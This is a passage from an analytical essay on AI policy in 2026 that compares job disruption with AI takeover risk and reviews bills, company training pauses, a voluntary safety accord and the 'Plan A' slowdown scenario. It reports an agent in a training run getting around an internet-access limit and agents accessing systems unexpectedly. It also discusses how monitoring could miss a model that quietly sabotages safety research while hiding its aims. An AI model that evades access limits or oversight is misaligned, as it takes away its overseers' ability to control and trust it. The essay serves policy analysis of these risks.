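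Other proposals would spend money on workers. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, wants a fund for retraining and for grants to employers who keep their staff, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked Congress on 4 December to fund retraining and to use the tax system to favour employment over automation. IBTimes UK's *Bill Gates Warns 'Many Jobs Will Disappear, Some Permanently'* (2026) reports that he considers AI's effect on jobs relatively small so far, but thinks lawmakers will have too little time to respond if they wait for widespread disruption.

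In the November elections, the side opposed to data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded groups that wanted faster AI development had trouble turning their money into victories. Democrats won both houses of Congress.

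AI's effect on the congressional vote is less clear. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their choice and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But a Republican pollster told a *Newsweek* event that AI came last among the issues that drove votes, at 1%. Most of the difference probably comes from how the questions were worded. A voter can call many issues major, but if she has to name the one that decided her vote, she may well choose prices. Politicians therefore have good reason to oppose an unpopular data centre, but less reason to spend years on a difficult reform of unemployment insurance.

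### The response to loss of control in 2026

Members of Congress have also introduced bills to address loss of control. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June with support from both parties, would require leading developers to report incidents and accept independent audits. Crowell & Moring says it would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In September, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Casar has sponsored bills on both dangers within two months.

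Interest continued after the elections. Lau and colleagues report that one of the FRONTIER Act's authors is rewriting it to add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models, but her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. These measures are still proposals, and any law would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Companies have moved faster, partly because their own systems' behavior alarmed them. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. In September it announced another pause for its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got around a limit on internet access. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

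Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

The White House then persuaded six companies to sign a voluntary accord on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The government was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

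The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the end of January. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the accord is still voluntary.

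So far, 2026 looks more like the slow rise in Shlegeris's argument than the fast one. Weaker systems misbehaved in public, and industry and government responded, concentrating on the failures they have seen. Under the accord, for example, companies will monitor whether models access computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did in July. That monitoring would not detect a system that obeyed every restriction while subtly corrupting safety research.

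### Is takeover still the neglected danger?

AI takeover is much less neglected than it was in 2022. Politicians have written bills about it, and companies have delayed profitable work because of problems related to it. Far more institutions still work on job loss, but the main American proposals on both dangers have yet to become law. Nobody has published a reliable count of the people and money devoted to each, so claims that one danger is ten or a hundred times as neglected as the other are guesses.

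Attention is also uneven within each danger. Suppose 100 people work on preventing AI takeover, and all of them study how to detect hidden aims in AI systems. If 1,900 newcomers join and all work on stopping agents from breaking out, the field is 20 times larger, but an extra person who studies hidden aims adds as much as before. Neglectedness therefore still favours work on hidden aims, though it is no longer a strong reason to favour takeover research in general.

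The gap between what worries voters and what could do permanent damage is widest for disruption. Longer benefits would help families through a bad year, and a vote against a data centre may keep a town's electricity cheaper, but neither limits who can give orders to an automated army or police force. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to investigate federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools, which comes closer to addressing that problem. Someone who wants to work on disruption for the sake of the long-run future should probably start there rather than join the campaign against data centres, which many people are already running.

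The new auditors will repeat work that companies already have strong reasons to do if they only check whether agents stay inside their permitted systems. If they also test for sabotage and hidden aims, they could fill part of the gap in work on takeover, and an extra team outside the companies would then add less.

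## Where the two aims help and hinder each other

Work on one danger often affects the other. A law requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI systems do would help safety inspectors and warn labour ministries of coming layoffs. Generous benefits for people who lose their jobs might calm the anger that would otherwise lead voters to demand limits on AI. Such measures can change both p and v in the leverage formula, so anyone comparing them has to add the two effects, or subtract one from the other if they conflict.

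### How disruption could affect the risk of takeover

Disruption takes time away from preventing AI takeover. A parliament busy with emergency benefits has less time for a law on AI audits. Disruption can also leave a country poorer and more divided, which lowers what Carlsmith calls backdrop capacity. An overloaded ministry will also hand work to AI systems before anyone has properly tested them.

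Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, describe further links between job loss and catastrophic risk. Some people who lose their jobs will have the skills to do great harm with AI, and hardship may make more of them willing to. Mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make international cooperation on AI harder. It could also raise tensions between countries and make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely.

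These links could make benefit payments matter for the long-run future. Suppose mass layoffs would raise the probability of takeover from 20% to 21%, and a well-run benefit scheme would prevent the increase. If a future without takeover is worth 0.5, the scheme adds 0.005 to the expected value of the future, as much as alignment research that cuts the risk by one percentage point. But Sterri and Skjelbred don't estimate how strong the links are. If the layoffs raised the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, the gain would be a hundred times smaller.

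Work to prevent AI takeover also affects societal disruption. Training that makes AI do what people ask also makes it more useful to employers, so it may bring layoffs forward. Keeping the strongest models in a few guarded data centres makes them harder to steal, but it also gives their owners an advantage over everyone else.

### The proposal to use unrest over automation

Disruption might also lower the risk of takeover by making people angry enough to stop AI development. Sterri and Skjelbred want to use that anger to win a lasting ban on advanced AI research, or at least a pause long enough for safety research to catch up. They are responding to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who suggested letting AI accidents happen and using them to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred think accidents are a poor basis for a campaign. Companies can dismiss a small accident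 as a fault they know how to fix, a large one may come too late, and a misaligned system may behave well until it can take over.

Job losses are harder to explain away. If AI replaces workers quickly, many will be unemployed while they search or retrain, and some won't retrain because they expect AI to take their next job too. Unions and small businesses could then join the people who worry about takeover, and labour movements could press many governments at once. This depends on a sudden shock, because if jobs disappear slowly, governments can placate opponents with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to learn new skills.

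Sterri and Skjelbred accept the uncomfortable consequence that campaigners might have to support faster automation for now and oppose policies that soften it, such as labour protections and a basic income. Their proposal therefore conflicts directly with most early action on disruption.

They call such a strategy ethically dubious but less objectionable than allowing accidents. Firms may normally replace workers with machines if they give proper notice, and automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run. This comparison overlooks a difference in purpose. The campaign works only if the dismissed workers suffer, whereas a firm that automates its accounts department loses nothing if its former clerks find better jobs the next day.

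It also needs secrecy, because workers won't trust campaigners who helped cause the layoffs. One group would have to speed up automation while another organised the resistance. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether anyone could keep this secret. Campaigners could instead organise people who lose their jobs anyway, and support benefits for them. That would probably create less pressure for a ban, but nobody would have to make the layoffs worse.

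The unrest may also come too late, because companies can build a dangerous model long before workplaces reorganise to use it. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will stop paying unless AI earns money, so companies must sell each generation of models to fund the next. But a company can earn a great deal without causing mass unemployment. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year. A company with revenue of $1 trillion would be earning only 2.5% of that, and would have no trouble finding investors. Kokotajlo also complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much safer to automate those last.

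The evidence so far supports the objection. The fall in junior hiring has been slow and hard to see, and much of the public's anger has gone into blocking data centres. The proposal would look better if large, sudden layoffs began while AI systems were still clearly too weak to take over. The people who lost their jobs would also have to demand limits on research. As Sterri and Skjelbred point out, a ban only on using AI would leave companies free to build stronger models and release them all at once when the ban ended.

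### Why the public's reaction is hard to predict

A broader problem for any plan that relies on one public reaction is that people may react to AI in opposing ways. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing harmful changes that reinforce each other while almost nobody fights back. He expects many people to resist, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and others to defend AI because their livelihoods depend on it.

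In Jedlička's account, people respond to what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A rumour that a bank is failing can make customers withdraw so much money that it does fail. Likewise, workers who blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management may march against AI companies. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of superhuman AI changes how people develop or govern it. This could happen before superhuman AI exists, and could even prevent it from being built.

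Voters might react by forcing a halt, but a government might also crush the protests and emerge stronger, or supporters of AI might turn on the people trying to restrain it. Reactions would also differ between countries. Jedlička thinks the European Union's protections for workers may help it absorb job losses that would cause conflict elsewhere.

Unrest could therefore raise or lower the overall risk of takeover. Suppose it has a 15% chance of producing a ban that cuts the risk by 15 percentage points, and a 25% chance of producing an authoritarian government that raises the risk by 10 points. On average, unrest would then raise the risk by 0.25 points (0.25 × 10 − 0.15 × 15). If the chance of a ban were 30%, unrest would instead lower the risk by an average of 2 points.

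Jedlička gives no probabilities, and he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. His paper is better evidence against confident plans than for any particular future. It supports measures that would be useful whether or not the public revolts.

### Measures that could serve both aims

Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far AI companies have automated their research, to prepare ways of steering and restraining an intelligence explosion, and to help society adapt to one.

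Governments know little about automated research because companies use their newest systems internally first. Existing reporting laws either don't cover this use adequately or don't specify what companies must measure. Under the proposal, companies would report what share of research contributions AI systems make and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. They would also report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, which would help economists estimate r, the returns to research effort. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, as inspectors from the American nuclear regulator do inside power plants. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds that developers should be able to detect AI agents that start unauthorised training runs, and should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic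 risks.

Such reports could reveal that a company's staff no longer understand how it trains its models. A labour ministry could also learn from them what a new system can do months before employers can buy it, and a company could find it harder to hide a large lead. But if only the president's office reads the reports, a president who wants to use the strongest systems against opponents will know where to find those systems, so legislators and independent auditors need access too.

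Powers to restrain AI development are easier to abuse. Chan and colleagues suggest limits on how much capability may rise within a given period, and procedures for pausing particular research in data centres. They warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except its favourite. Slowing the other companies might reduce the risk from racing, but it would also help that government and its chosen company seize power.

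Chan and colleagues want to bring AI safely into government to help society adapt. With a secure model as capable as the ones they regulate, officials could check both a company's safety claims and a forecast of benefit spending. But this access could also make agencies dependent on AI, which would make a takeover easier. Agencies could reduce this risk by comparing systems from several developers and keeping staff who can do the work without AI, though comparing systems would help much less if they all had the same hidden aim. Chan and colleagues also want citizens' groups to have AI that can detect and document unlawful uses of AI, including by the state.

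AI tools for forecasting and negotiation could also serve both aims. A forecasting system with a good public track record might warn a government that layoffs will peak in 18 months, or that a planned model will be too strong for existing safeguards. An AI inspector could read a rival country's secret training records and report only whether they show a treaty violation. Developers can start building these tools without anyone else's agreement, whereas a pause may require every leading company to take part.

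Extra effort on such tools matters most when it changes the order of events, for instance by producing a reliable inspection tool six months before an intelligence explosion rather than six months after. Businesses will already pay for better forecasts, so funders could probably add more by supporting work on treaty inspection, which has few customers. However, a small group could also use these tools to coordinate a coup.

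### A decade of slower development

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is a detailed attempt to reduce both dangers at once. The non-profit, which Kokotajlo leads, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation in the form of a story, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets each country take the time it needs without fearing that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

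The deal starts with chips, because only a few companies can design or make advanced ones. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the two countries would control new chips at the factory and trace old ones through sales records. The project expects them to find 98.5% of existing chips. These would go into licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could check what the other was doing. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

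AI companies would publish how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. Both countries would raise a shared ceiling on capability, giving other companies and countries time to catch up. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Developers would confine these systems to guarded data centres, have AI from other companies and countries monitor them, and use vast numbers of them to work on alignment. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

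The economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by 2036 or 2037. A "citizens' dividend" would begin at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reach $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Plan A therefore accepts mass job loss, but makes it happen years before superintelligence, while people can still organise and vote, and uses the growth to pay them.

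Alexander gives three reasons why the plan doesn't go even slower. Treaties break down, as New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, did. One side may also have hidden the missing 1.5% of chips, and could use them to reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade. And chips and algorithms would improve until someone could train a dangerous model on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

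If the deal collapsed, both countries would have far more computing power than when they signed it, so they could race faster. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the data centres the other had built since signing. The American centres might be built in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

The approximate formula for leverage doesn't work for Plan A, which would change both p and v by a lot. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is currently more likely than not, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even with Plan A. Suppose these judgements mean a takeover risk of 55% without Plan A and 15% with it, and suppose that spreading power more widely raises v from 0.5 to 0.6. The value of the future then rises from 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 to 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51, a gain of 0.285. The lower risk alone would add 0.2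 and the better future alone 0.045. The remaining 0.04 comes from achieving both.

On these numbers, making Plan A one percentage point more likely adds 0.00285, as much as cutting takeover risk by 0.57 percentage points in some other way. For someone who estimates the takeover risk without Plan A at 20%, the whole plan adds only 0.11, and each extra percentage point of probability adds 0.0011. The case for campaigning for Plan A depends heavily on how dangerous the present race is.

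### What critics say about Plan A

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan assumes the political change it most needs. He reports that its authors individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. 80,000 Hours gives 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it. The figures may differ because opinions have changed. Kokotajlo explained on a Lawfare podcast why he had already revised his estimate. The plan may still be worth the effort if a campaign can raise its odds, but a high chance of collapse greatly reduces what the campaign would achieve.

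A late collapse of the deal would be especially dangerous. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that an intelligence explosion would run 25 times as fast if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. Destroying the new data centres could prevent much of this acceleration if both governments were really willing to do it, but it would not erase what researchers had learned about better algorithms.

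A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* doubts that the pause at expert level could hold, arguing that millions of AI systems as capable as top experts could not work for years without producing superintelligence. Plan A relies on auditors to prevent this, who would have to tell forbidden research from permitted alignment work even when both used the same methods.

Séb Krier criticises the plan for leaving too little room for trial and error. The project answers in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the opposite is true. Slower development does give people more time to learn from failures, but two rival governments may find it harder to change a treaty than a company would to change its own policy.

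A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why an American government that feared the AI companies would not simply take them over. Doing so could end the race between the companies, but it would also give the government control of the country's strongest AI.

### When one aim works against the other

If the United States merged its leading AI companies into one project, they would no longer have to race one another and could use more of any lead over China to work on safety. But whoever ran the project might be able to use its AI against courts, opponents and voters. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that superintelligence would be extremely effective in internal political struggles, where nuclear weapons are not very effective. A single project could also provoke other countries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to sabotage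 any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone.

In the earlier example, cutting takeover risk by one point was worth 0.005, and cutting the chance of permanent rule by a small group by one point was worth 0.004. A central project that lowered takeover risk by four points would therefore do more harm than good if it raised the chance of permanent rule by more than five points. To judge a real project, people would need to know how much of the danger comes from American companies racing each other and how much from the race with China, whether independent inspectors could find out whom the project's AI obeys, and whether rivals would attack the project.

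Wide access has the opposite problem. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* says that models anyone can download help prevent concentration of power but require strong defences against misuse. They also make restraint harder, because a government that could inspect ten data centres can't recall a model that a million people have copied. But people could have access without copies under the interoperability rules that Greenblatt proposes, which would let outsiders retrain a model while it stays on secure computers.

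How widely to release a model depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers, which looks more likely for software than for biology. It also depends on how much computing power someone needs to do serious harm with the model. If that takes a large data centre, a government can still control the computers after the model has spread. If a laptop is enough, the only chance to prevent misuse may be before release.

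Some measures slow AI research but speed up disruption. For example, Kokotajlo suggests that governments could require AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and development. A company that now splits its computing power equally would have 60% less for research and 60% more for customers. Its AI would improve more slowly, but more employers could use it to replace staff. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much the company's research would slow down, and on whether employers are holding back because computing power is scarce or because reorganising an office takes years.

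Slowing down also prolongs exposure to dangers that advanced AI might help remove, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics. If these dangers have a 0.1% chance per year of destroying the future, and AI would end them, a ten-year delay loses about 1% of the future's expected value. With a starting takeover risk of 20%, the delay has to cut that risk by about 0.8 percentage points to make up for this loss. If the annual chance were 1%, the delay would have to cut takeover risk by about 8.5 points.

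The choice therefore depends on the yearly risk from these other dangers and on what developers would do with the extra time. Ten years of alignment research might cut takeover risk by far more than 8.5 points, but the delay might not cut it at all if companies spent it secretly preparing for the next race. Someone who gives extra weight to people alive today also has to count those who would die of diseases that faster AI progress would have cured. Alexander expects Plan A's expert-level AI to cure cancer by 2035, five years before superintelligence, so a delay of that kind might harm patients much less than a complete halt.
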